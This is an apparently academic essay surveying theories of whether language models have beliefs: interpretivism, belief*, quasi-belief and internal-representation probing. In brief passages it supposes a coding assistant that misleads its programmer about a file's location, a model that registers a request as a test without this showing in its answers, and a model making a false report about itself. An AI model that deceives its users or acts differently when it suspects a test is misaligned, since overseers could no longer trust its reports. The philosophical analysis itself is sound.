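| Utility of fixing a display bug | 1 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of inspecting the parser | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected utility of inspecting the display code | 0.2 | 0.2 |
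| Expected utility of asking the programmer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On either interpretation the assistant inspects the parser, and would ask the programmer if it could not. The agreement is no accident of these numbers. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s) × u(a, s)

where P(s) is the credence that the world is in state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. An interpreter can replace P with any other credences Q, as long as Q gives no possible state a credence of zero, and replace each utility with

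v(a, s) = P(s) × u(a, s) / Q(s)

Multiplying v by Q restores the original product, so every act keeps the same expected utility.

Giving the assistant more evidence doesn't help us choose between the interpretations either. On both, an error message that is five times as likely if the bug is in the display code would make the assistant inspect that code instead. We could ask the assistant where it thinks the bug is, but its answer is another act, which it may choose for reasons other than accuracy.

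Dennett, who accepts some indeterminacy, can reply that charity and simplicity keep it small. Here both favour the left-hand column, because a good assistant would care equally about both bugs unless told otherwise. If the developer's instructions had said that parser bugs cost the company four times as much, the right-hand column would be more reasonable. Charity is often harder to apply than it is here, because we may be unsure what a model wants, as Smith and colleagues observed.

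This objection doesn't make every belief indeterminate. In both columns, the assistant believes that there is a bug and that the parser reads the settings file. But the formula also allows a credence of only 0.1 that the bug is in the parser, if fixing a parser bug has a utility of 8. We then can't even tell from behaviour which location the assistant thinks more likely, and have to rely on charity to decide. Evidence about internals might be a better guide. Suppose researchers found an internal state that changed with the evidence about where the bug was but stayed the same when the instructions made one bug more important. The value of that state would give us a reason to prefer one column to the other, and the interpretivist would have to explain whether it merely helps us find the best interpretation or helps make that interpretation correct.

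### Words that import human psychology

One can also accept that the intentional stance predicts what models do but question whether we should say they have beliefs. Saying that someone believes or knows something ordinarily implies that they have a human kind of psychology. If interpretivists attribute beliefs to a model because the stance predicts its behavior, when its psychology is unknown or absent, they will imply things that are false or at least unsupported.

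Shanahan raised this worry in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns against describing language models with "philosophically loaded" words such as "knows" and "thinks". Saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed is harmless, because nobody thinks the watch can learn from the mistake. But language models are so fluent that people may take similar remarks about them literally.

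Shanahan holds that a language model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, and that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" is a figure of speech. In his example, Alice asks both her friend Bob and BOT, a program built on a language model, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both correctly answer Burundi, so Alice may say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it in a book or go and look. BOT's model only supplies words that are likely to come next.

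Shanahan left open the possibility that a system built on a language model could have beliefs. His main condition was that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and he thought the intentional stance more compelling for systems that consult outside sources. BOT could not do this, but the coding assistant searches the disk when a command fails, so it meets at least part of the condition. His distinction between a model and the larger system that contains it is still useful, because the whole system, not the model alone, locates the file.

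In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, a manuscript of May 2026, DeVita directs the complaint at interpretivism itself. He argues that most philosophers and cognitive scientists use "believe" and "know" to refer to states of minds and brains. By those standards, when people said that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was pondering a move, it may only have been processing data about positions. DeVita also criticises an Anthropic report that found internal representations of emotion concepts influencing a model's output and described the model as having "functional emotions". He says that something can function as an emotion only according to a correct theory of emotion, and there is no agreed theory. He thinks the same problem applies to belief and knowledge, and proposes replacing such words with psychologically neutral ones.

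The lack of an agreed theory seems a weak reason to avoid the word "belief". Philosophers disagree about human belief too, and few have stopped attributing beliefs to people. An interpretivist will also deny that the word refers to anything in the brain. As Lederman and Mahowald note, ancient people were often right about what one another believed, despite being badly wrong about human biology. DeVita has a stronger point about listeners. If people who hear that a model believes something infer that it has a mind like theirs, the word misleads them even if the attribution is correct.

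Many people claim that a model can't believe anything because it is only multiplying matrices or predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that explaining a model's behavior this way makes beliefs redundant only if the explanation is incompatible with one in terms of belief and is the better of the two. The two are probably compatible, since we can explain a person's actions by their neurons without denying that they have beliefs. Similarly, predicting the next token after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and training a model to predict tokens doesn't prevent it from learning to add.

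The mechanical explanation, that the model predicts the next token, isn't clearly better either, because it fits every possible output equally well and so doesn't tell us which to expect. Grzankowski and colleagues use the Sally–Anne test as an example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the subject has to say where Sally will look for it. A model that passes because it can keep track of other people's beliefs should also pass quite different tests of that ability, whereas one that matches superficial patterns should fail many of them. The mechanical explanation is compatible with both possibilities.

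Other critics argue that a model can't have any attitudes because of its history. Emily Bender and her coauthors claimed in 2021 that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model may learn to represent people's intentions in order to predict what they write or to please human raters, and that nobody has shown that understanding requires a particular history.

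They accept debunking in some cases. A model that has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings will produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so its reports are poor evidence of consciousness. Shevlin describes an equally clear failure of self-report from 2025, when Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices. The model announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

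Shevlin, a coauthor of *Deflating Deflationism*, argues that mental concepts differ in how much they imply about mechanism. Around 4 percent of people report having little or no mental imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Many of them can still do tasks that other people do by rotating an object in their imagination. We say they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, so having imagery must mean doing them in a particular way. Shevlin calls such concepts deep and includes nausea among them. He considers belief relatively shallow, because we attribute it on the basis of stable patterns in behaviour and care little about what produces them. If so, a model's unfamiliar architecture is a poor reason to doubt that it has beliefs, though it is a good reason to doubt that it feels nausea.

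Representationalists dispute that belief is shallow, as Shevlin acknowledges. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, for example, hold that beliefs form automatically and that evidence against them feels unpleasant, and a language model is unlikely to meet that standard. Shevlin answers that scientists can study a broader kind if it suits their purpose. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different types of receptor cell, and a biologist interested in vision generally will want a concept that covers both. But a biologist interested only in vertebrates will want a narrower concept, and the analogy doesn't show whether our concept of belief is like the broad one or the narrow one.

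Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that ordinary usage is some evidence, since so many people already say that models believe and want things. But people also attribute more to models than Grzankowski and colleagues would like. In a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, which Shevlin cites, about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious.

### Models as libraries

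If a model's behaviour can be explained well without beliefs, interpretivism's own standards could rule out attributing beliefs to it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her coauthors offer such an explanation, which treats a language model as a cultural technology that passes on what people have already thought, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald add the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

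Models often write sentences that nobody has written before, which a printing press never does. Lederman and Mahowald think the library view can explain this. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. Suppose a program instead replaces the names in sentences with random ones, and turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words come from meaningful uses and its grammar comes from a meaningful sentence. A program that drew single words at random might also happen to print the sentence about Shakespeare, but nothing would connect the words to one another, so they would mean no more than marks left in sand by the wind. A language model is more like the program that swaps names, because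 whether it writes intelligible text depends on whether it was trained on intelligible text.

New names are harder to explain because they can't get their reference from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and relate some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no one had used it for him. A model can also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist until it drew them. If the model has no intentions, the reference of these names must come from someone else's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates.

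- **The raters who give feedback during training.** Models without this training can probably use new names too.
- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures, including ones that nobody has thought of. But one team might build a model to chat and another might build the same model to measure the probability of sentences, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could refer to anything.
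- **The user.** A computer feeding random text to the model might produce the same request by chance, and the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising candidate, but it allows too much. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before wet days, an English speaker could learn about the weather from it, but the croak would not be an English word.

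Interpretivists have a simpler answer, that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Defenders of the library view could reject some of the judgements behind these examples and insist, for instance, that a reply to a random prompt refers to nothing. They could also say that "Marion Starlight" is short for a description, "the person of whom all this is true", whose words get their meaning from the training text. But someone would have to introduce the name as short for that description, and on the library view the model can't. The problem is real, but it assumes that the model's text means something.

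### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject that assumption. Their argument has two premises:

1. What someone writes has a literal meaning only if they have suitable intentions.
2. Language models can't have intentions of this kind.

If this view is right, a model's outputs have no literal meaning. There is then no problem about what "Marion Starlight" refers to, and "the file is in src" is not an assertion from which anyone could infer a belief.

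The need for intentions is clearest with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. What she said seems false, so her word must have referred to the animal, as she intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all language, because any string of marks has endlessly many possible interpretations. For them, an implicit intention is enough, meaning a connection between what is represented inside the speaker and what the speaker says. The speaker doesn't have to think about the intention.

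Some critics argue that language models lack even implicit intentions. A tokenizer often cuts text into fragments that mean nothing on their own. It gives "bat" the same number whether the word means the animal or the club, and the model turns that number into the same vector, or list of numbers, each time. The model learns only which tokens tend to follow which, and it chooses each one with some randomness. On their view, we find the outputs informative because we read them as if a competent speaker had written them, just as we might read a sentence in the trail left by an ant.

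One response comes from semantic externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head determine what words refer to. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen consider someone who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. She is still talking about Peano when she repeats the claim, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. The model got the name in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that she must also intend to use the name as others do. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Externalism still requires this intention, though it may be very modest.

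The premise that models have no suitable intentions is easier to attack. A model begins with the same vector for every "bat", but each layer then adds information from the surrounding text, so the activations for "bat" in a sentence about cricket differ from those in a sentence about caves. Sita has two concepts of a bat, and the one she is using explains what she says. Researchers can investigate whether the model's different activations explain its outputs in a similar way, a question that the way it divides text into tokens doesn't settle. Randomness is irrelevant, since an operator can remove most of it by lowering the temperature, and nobody would expect that to make the outputs meaningful.

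Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that a model's outputs inherit meaning from its training text. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but different meanings, and whose texts contain exactly the same patterns of words. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that it responds to patterns of words and not to meaning. But a photocopier would also produce the same marks from either community's books, and they agree that photocopies are meaningful. If a photocopy can inherit meaning even though the photocopier is insensitive to it, then insensitivity to meaning is not enough to show that a model's outputs can't.

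Even if the argument succeeded, the interpretivist could still use the coding assistant's actions as evidence. When the assistant issues a command to open src, the computer opens src, whether or not the assistant meant anything by the command.

### From the objections to the alternatives

Block's machine and the two explanations of the assistant's search for a bug pose the same difficulty for interpretivism, because in each case systems that behave alike differ, or seem to differ, in what they believe. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about which description is correct therefore has a reason to examine the systems' internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of intentions gives another reason, since it depends on which internal states explain a model's words.

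More research on internals would not satisfy Shanahan or DeVita, who object to what listeners infer. A more modest word could satisfy them if it implied only what the evidence supports, and we could apply the same word to a chess computer without absurdity. These objections give less support to denial. To justify it, defenders of the library view would have to explain new names and the behaviour of agents without attributing intentions, or Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to show from a model's activations that nothing in it functions as an intention.

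## Behavioural accounts that claim less

An account of belief can start from behaviour, as interpretivism does, and still claim less than Dennett did. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defines belief as a pattern of behaviour, thought and experience, and proposes a separate word, belief*, for systems that may have no experience. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), keeps the interpretivist's definition of belief but uses it to define a new term, quasi-belief. We can use either term to predict what a coding assistant will do next without first deciding whether it has a mind.

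### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something in suitable circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when dropped. For Schwitzgebel, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair, and so on. The list is endless, and anyone who understands the belief can add to it. Each disposition holds only if other things are equal, so the believer may say nothing to a sensitive friend who is proud of a new pair, or may wear some to put off an unwelcome suitor.

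Some of these dispositions are behavioural. Others are cognitive, such as a tendency to draw a conclusion, or phenomenal, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences such as surprise. Schwitzgebel calls the view superficialism because only this surface pattern of dispositions counts. The brain and its stored representations matter only because they produce it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in having such tendencies, so someone with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be equally extraverted. The view also explains how a person can have endless beliefs about the number of planets. Someone who believes that there are eight is disposed to deny that there are ten, or eleven, whether or not their memory has an entry for each number.

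Schwitzgebel counts Dennett and Davidson as superficialists too, since for them the brain matters only indirectly. But Dennett's predictor starts from an ideally rational agent, while Schwitzgebel compares the system directly with the pattern that people associate with the belief, so his definition mentions neither an ideal agent nor an interpreter. For example, a man might say that flying is safe and book flights without hesitation, but grip the armrests whenever the plane shakes. An interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of all this, or treat some of it as error. Schwitzgebel can say that the man has part of the pattern and lacks the rest. If he lacks enough of it, he is an in-between case, and it is not quite right to say either that he believes flying is safe or that he doesn't.

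The assistant may have inspected the parser first because it thought the bug was probably there or because it cared more about parser bugs. Including experience also helps separate these explanations, which a narrower dispositionalism can't do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Stalnaker defines desire in terms of belief in the same way, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. On Schwitzgebel's view, the explanations also differ in what a person would feel. Someone who thought the bug was probably in the parser would be surprised to find it elsewhere, whereas someone who merely cared more about the parser would mainly be disappointed.

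Schwitzgebel's intuitive argument for the view involves an alien that sees an advertisement for the dungarees, recoils, exclaims something in its own language, and would buy a pair only as a joke. Most of us would say that it believes they are hideous, however strange its insides. His practical argument starts from our reasons for wanting to know what people believe. Suppose that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan only "schmelieves" it, because Jordan has the same dispositions but an unusual inner architecture. Anyone buying birthday presents for them would want a word for what they share. That word would soon be more useful than "believe" in the narrower sense, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already had this broader meaning, or should have had it.

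The practical argument works well against theories that require a particular architecture, but it also threatens Schwitzgebel's own requirement that belief involve experience. Someone deciding whom to trust with a settings file wants a word for what a careful colleague and a careful program share, whether or not the program feels anything. Schwitzgebel answers that we also care about inner lives, because we want to know whether a friend who says one thing is thinking the opposite. That is true of friends, but few programmers wonder about a coding assistant's inner life when they ask where it thinks a file is.

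### Belief without the experience

On this view, a system with no experience at all could be an in-between believer at best. Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether advanced AI systems are conscious, and people will need to talk about what the systems are likely to do in the meantime. He therefore introduces belief*, which requires the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions that reduce to networks of behavioural ones. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, roughly:

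- it consistently says so when someone asks;
- it often says so when this bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws conclusions from it and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it will write next;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets evidence to the contrary.

The conditions are imprecise, and Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage, because our criteria for personality traits are imprecise too. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs and sometimes below them. He concluded that the models probably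 had no beliefs* on these matters, although they were very reliable about Paris. Both models are old now, but the test can still be used on newer ones. A model that gets the elements right every time, and reasons correctly from the answer, has a belief* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked.

Robots give people even more reason to talk this way. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time the robot goes to the drawer, finds nothing, announces that the pills are supposed to be there, and starts a search. People will naturally say that the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel predicts that they will drop the asterisk from "belief*" because it is awkward to say, and that the word "belief" will gradually change its meaning until the question of whether robots really believe seems like a philosopher's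 quibble. He accepts that he is an instrumentalist about belief*, meaning that he treats it as no more than a tool for prediction, but denies that he is one about belief.

His prediction is a problem for anyone who hoped that belief* would answer Shanahan's and DeVita's complaint about misleading words. If speakers drop the asterisk before listeners stop associating belief with minds, listeners will infer what the asterisk was meant to rule out.

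### Whether such beliefs are real

If a surface pattern is enough to make belief attributions true, are beliefs real? Krzysztof Posłajko, whose *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) cites Schwitzgebel's view as an inspiration, calls his position antirealist. According to Schwitzgebel, Posłajko holds that people ordinarily take a belief to be a stored inner state that causes what they do. If there are no such states, or if they don't form a natural kind, the ordinary concept is misleading and we ought to revise it. Posłajko still thinks that beliefs exist, that attributing them can be true and useful, and that people are mistaken only about what kind of thing a belief is.

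Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept of belief is mixed. People talk as if beliefs were stored inside them, but when they consider imaginary creatures with very different insides, they often judge by surface features. Saying that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain doesn't commit us to an inner cause either, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile. He concludes that one legitimate way to make the concept precise is dispositional. Beliefs in this sense are real enough, just as fish are, even though "fish" is not a tidy biological category.

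The disagreement about ordinary usage matters more here than the labels "realist" and "antirealist". If Posłajko is right about ordinary usage, saying that the assistant believed the file was in src implies something about a stored inner state, and research on the assistant's internals could show that the implication is false. On Schwitzgebel's reading, such research would only explain how the assistant produces the pattern. He adds that antirealists have a special reason to welcome belief*. If no fact independent of our usage determines what belief is, we can extend the word to machines when that becomes convenient.

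### Quasi-belief

Chalmers avoids the question of what the ordinary word means. Compare the two positions:

Interpretivism: a system believes p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing p.

Quasi-interpretivism: a system quasi-believes p if it is behaviourally interpretable as believing p.

Interpretivism and quasi-interpretivism use the same test. As DeVita quotes him, Chalmers requires an interpretation to help predict behaviour in a wide range of cases. But interpretivism is a theory of belief, something we already talk about, so it can be false, while quasi-interpretivism only says how Chalmers will use a word. Block's lookup table, for example, is a problem only for interpretivism. Quasi-interpretivism implies that the machine quasi-believes that Paris is in France, which Block could accept.

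Quasi-desires work in the same way, and the two together explain action much as beliefs and desires do. If a model quasi-believes that a solution would be the most helpful one and quasi-desires to be as helpful as it can, then it will give that solution, other things being equal. The coding assistant opens src because it quasi-believes that the file is there and quasi-desires to edit it. An interpretivist, a representationalist and someone who denies that machines have minds can all accept this explanation and go on to discuss what the assistant will do if the file isn't there.

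### A vacuum cleaner and a chatbot

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have and need not involve any mental states. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) quotes his example of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a map of an apartment. We can interpret it as believing that the apartment occupies a certain space and as wanting to cover that space. This interpretation is of some use in predicting what the vacuum will do. If someone has closed a door since the last cleaning, we can expect it to head for the doorway and then turn back.

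Applying this easily counts against a theory of belief, because most people are sure that vacuum cleaners have no beliefs. People have no such prior opinion about quasi-beliefs, so "quasi-belief", as a stipulated term, needs only to be useful. Congdon doubts that it is useful. He argues that even ELIZA could count as quasi-desiring to know more about its user, and that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model doesn't feel like a matter of degree. A vocabulary that covers both leaves us little better off, and we will eventually have to determine whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

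ELIZA hardly qualifies, however. If we treat it as curious, we can predict that it will ask questions but not which ones, so the interpretation doesn't predict its behaviour in a wide range of cases.

There is also evidence that a purely behavioural test can separate modern models from one another. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested how well attributing a degree of belief to a model predicts what it does, leaving aside whether interpretivism is true. They used 500 cases from each of three fields. The unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test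 the patient. They used some of the answers to infer a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and then used z to predict the other answers.

Many of the decision questions implied a threshold τ, the probability above which the model should act. If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, for example, τ is 1/3. For these questions, one version of their method relates the probability P that the model acts to z as follows:

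ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))]

Here α is the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how sharply it responds to the threshold. Suppose that α is 0, τ is 1/3 and z is 0.5, so that the model ought to act. If β is 1, the odds that it acts are 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If β is 5, they are 2^5 to 1, or 97 percent. When z is only 0.2, and the model ought not to act, it acts 33 percent of the time if β is 1 and 3 percent of the time if β is 5. A model with a low β tends to do what it ought to, but we can't rely on it in any single case.

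Stronger models' choices came closer to following a threshold. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Allowing a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions, which suggests that one degree of belief captured most of what connected a strong model's answers. For the most capable models, the method remained accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two fields and tested it on the third.

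Even with these results, very simple systems can still qualify as having quasi-beliefs. A risk calculator that applied whatever threshold it received would do very well on kidney disease, though it could not attempt Werewolf. But the results show that we can measure how coherent a system's quasi-beliefs are and how many subjects they cover, which is enough to distinguish the calculator from the model. Congdon may still feel that he is talking to something different in kind from ELIZA. If the difference is one of experience or understanding, no behavioural term could be expected to capture it. He suggests saying that models "predict" and "steer" instead of believing and desiring, but these words apply to simple systems just as easily. A robot vacuum with a map predicts where the walls are and steers around them.

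### Hollow explanations

DeVita thinks that quasi-beliefs give hollow explanations that are psychological in name only. He also warns that AI systems might have rich computational states unlike those of humans or animals, and that a quasi-interpretivist could miss them.

The first complaint recalls Molière's joke about the doctor who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. "It opened src because it quasi-believed the file was there" would be equally empty if the command were our only reason for attributing the quasi-belief and the attribution implied nothing else. But the attribution also implies what the assistant will say if someone asks where the file is, and similar attributions imply different behaviour. An assistant that quasi-believed that all settings files are in src would look there for a second settings file even if the notes listed that one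 elsewhere. The explanation is therefore not empty, although it lacks a mechanism, as any explanation by dispositions does.

The warning about missed states is more serious. Suppose a model registers that a request looks like a test, but this doesn't affect its answer. An interpreter who has made sense of the answer has no reason to look for such a state. A complete account of the model's potential behaviour would reveal the state if it affected what the model did in some other situation, but researchers observe only a sample of situations. Quasi-interpretivism allows them to examine the model's internals as well, and DeVita accepts that his own method, which maps a system's information states, may be compatible with it. However, researchers may stop investigating once the behaviour makes sense.

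### What the prefix leaves open

"Quasi-belief" is also easy to misunderstand. Chalmers uses it to leave open whether something is a belief, but in ordinary English "quasi-" often suggests that something is not the real thing. DeVita correctly reports that Chalmers is neutral, but then describes a quasi-attitude as attitude-like behaviour "lacking the accompanying cognition, phenomenology, or mental content". The claim that these are missing would need an argument.

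Someone can both quasi-believe and believe the same thing. A programmer who opens src first, and says that the file is there, is interpretable as believing it, so she quasi-believes it, and she also believes it. In the abstract for a lecture on the same subject, Chalmers says that language models are "at least" quasi-agents, which suggests that a quasi-agent can also be an agent. Quasi-belief is also not a lower grade of belief that every believer must have. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that have thoughts and hopes about the weather but no disposition to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, they have beliefs without quasi-beliefs.

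How strongly a quasi-belief suggests a belief is a separate question. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish a quasi-subject that believes something from one that only behaves as if it does. A language model's human-like behaviour could also be explained by its training, because developers train models to reproduce what people write. Animals that show signs of pain, by contrast, did not learn them by imitating other animals in pain.

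Chandaria and colleagues are mainly concerned with consciousness, where the point is strong. It is weaker in the settings file example. The assistant got the location from the notes, not from its training text, so imitation alone doesn't explain why it opened src rather than another folder.

### One file under three definitions

The three notions often agree, but not always. In the table, "belief" follows Schwitzgebel's definition, which includes experience as part of the pattern, and the assistant has no experience.

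| | Belief | Belief* | Quasi-belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer opens src first and says that the file is there | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant does the same, and uses the location in other tasks | In between | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant opens src first but names another folder when asked | At most in between | In between | Only if one interpretation covers both |
| A robot vacuum heads for a doorway that is on its map | No, or barely | No, or barely | Yes |

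An interpretivist who rejects Schwitzgebel's requirement would give the same answers in the first column as in the last. If the assistant does have experiences of the right kind, every answer in the second row becomes "yes", even though the assistant's commands are the same.

Belief* and quasi-belief differ in the last two rows. The vacuum passes Chalmers's test because the interpretation predicts its movements, but it has few of the dispositions we associate with believing something about an apartment. It can't tell anyone where the doorway is, and if told that the builders were coming, it couldn't infer that the doorway might be blocked.

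The assistant with the conflicting answers is harder to classify. For belief*, one notes which dispositions it has and which it lacks. For quasi-belief, one has to find an interpretation that makes sense of both the command and the answer. Perhaps the assistant quasi-believes that the file is in src and quasi-desires to mislead the programmer. An observer can test this by checking whether its answers become accurate when it has no reason to mislead. If they don't, there may be no good interpretation of the assistant as a single agent with a view about where the file is. The command and the answer may depend on separate stores of information, or on one store that the assistant uses differently when it acts and when it speaks. Researchers would have to examine its internals to find out which.

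## Looking for belief in a model's internals

When a coding assistant runs a command to open src but tells the programmer that the settings file is somewhere else, a representationalist treats both the command and the answer as evidence of what the assistant believes. The belief would be a state inside the assistant that represents where the file is. Friedman and Duede (2026) say in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that such a state must carry information, be able to affect what the system does, and have content that can be true or false. A desire could have all these features, so the state must also do the job that beliefs do.

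Representationalism is attractive mainly because it distinguishes between systems that behave alike. Block's lookup table and a person may say the same things about Paris, but the table only finds the next line, whereas the person presumably has a state that represents Paris and helps produce many different remarks. On this view, whether the assistant inspected the parser because it thought the bug was there or because it cared more about parser bugs also depends on what is inside it.

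*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a practical argument for looking for representations of belief inside a model. Economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying for accuracy. If someone who announces a credence of x in a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false, they can expect to earn the most by announcing their real credence. A model can't spend the money, but researchers can read all of its activations, change any of them, and run it again with no memory of the previous run, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that looking for such representations is the best method for language models, not that every believer must have them. They also argued that models act too little for their behaviour to reveal stable beliefs. That argument is weaker now that coding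 assistants search disks and run tests, but the argument from researchers' access to a model's internals still holds.

### When a state represents something

An activation is a number, so researchers need a theory of what makes it about one thing and not another. Chalmers finds two principles behind most such theories. Information principles explain what a state is about by its causes, and use principles explain it by its effects. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), test language models against four families of theory. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, and it did equally well in games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

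On informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke does about fire. Fred Dretske's strict definition says that a state carries the information that p only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Others require only that the state make p more likely. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from Othello-GPT's activations alone, whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. Dretske's definition makes error hard to explain, because a state that guarantees p can't occur when p is false. He answered that a state represents what it carried information about when the system finished learning to use it, and that it can be wrong later. An informational account of the assistant must allow for error in some such way, since the assistant's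 state about the file was wrong on the morning a colleague moved it.

Jerry Fodor also required representations to have effects, but a probe may find information that the model never uses. For example, Othello-GPT's activations might record only the list of moves, while the probe learned the rules and computed the board from them. Researchers test for this by editing the activations so that the probe reads a black square as white, then letting the computation continue and looking at the next move. Othello-GPT then made moves that were legal on the edited board. It could even do this for boards that no legal game could produce.

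Structural theories require the relations among a system's states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples that used only some compass directions, the model could describe positions using the others. After seeing the names of reds matched with numerical color values, it could do the same for blues. Patel and Pavlick inferred the model's inner structure from its outputs. Gurnee and Tegmark looked inside Llama-2 models in 2024, and the positions their probes assigned to places and events roughly matched real locations and dates. But structure alone can't determine what a state is about, since a street plan of one town also fits any other town with the same layout.

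Teleosemantic theories appeal to what a state is for. Toads have a perceptual state that occurs when something small, dark and moving is nearby, and it helped their ancestors catch more flies. On these theories, the state represents small, dark, moving things because natural selection favoured it for detecting them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give a model's states functions, because it favours weights that reduce the model's errors. A sceptic can accept this and ask whether a state's function is to track the facts about Paris or only what people write about Paris. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Chalmers, reply that tracking the facts may help to predict the text. This shows that training could produce states about the world, but not that any particular state is about the world.

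Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Fodor's further requirement that representations combine as thoughts do in ordinary reasoning. The evidence that models meet this requirement is mixed. Later researchers suggested that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones, and models that have learned that A is B often fail when asked about B. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but very complex and sensitive to context.

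They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. They are more tentative about whether models have dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief also requires. As evidence that they do, they cite coding agents that break a goal into parts, run tests and change their plan when it fails. As evidence against, they note that an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, that each session starts from nothing, and that training, developers' instructions and users' requests may give the agent competing tendencies. The first objection seems weak, because an employee who is told to edit a file can want to edit it. The second limits how long a belief lasts, but an agent could still have one during a session. The third is more serious, because beliefs explain actions only in combination with fairly steady goals.

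### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs | It marks half the statements in a list of well-known capitals wrongly |
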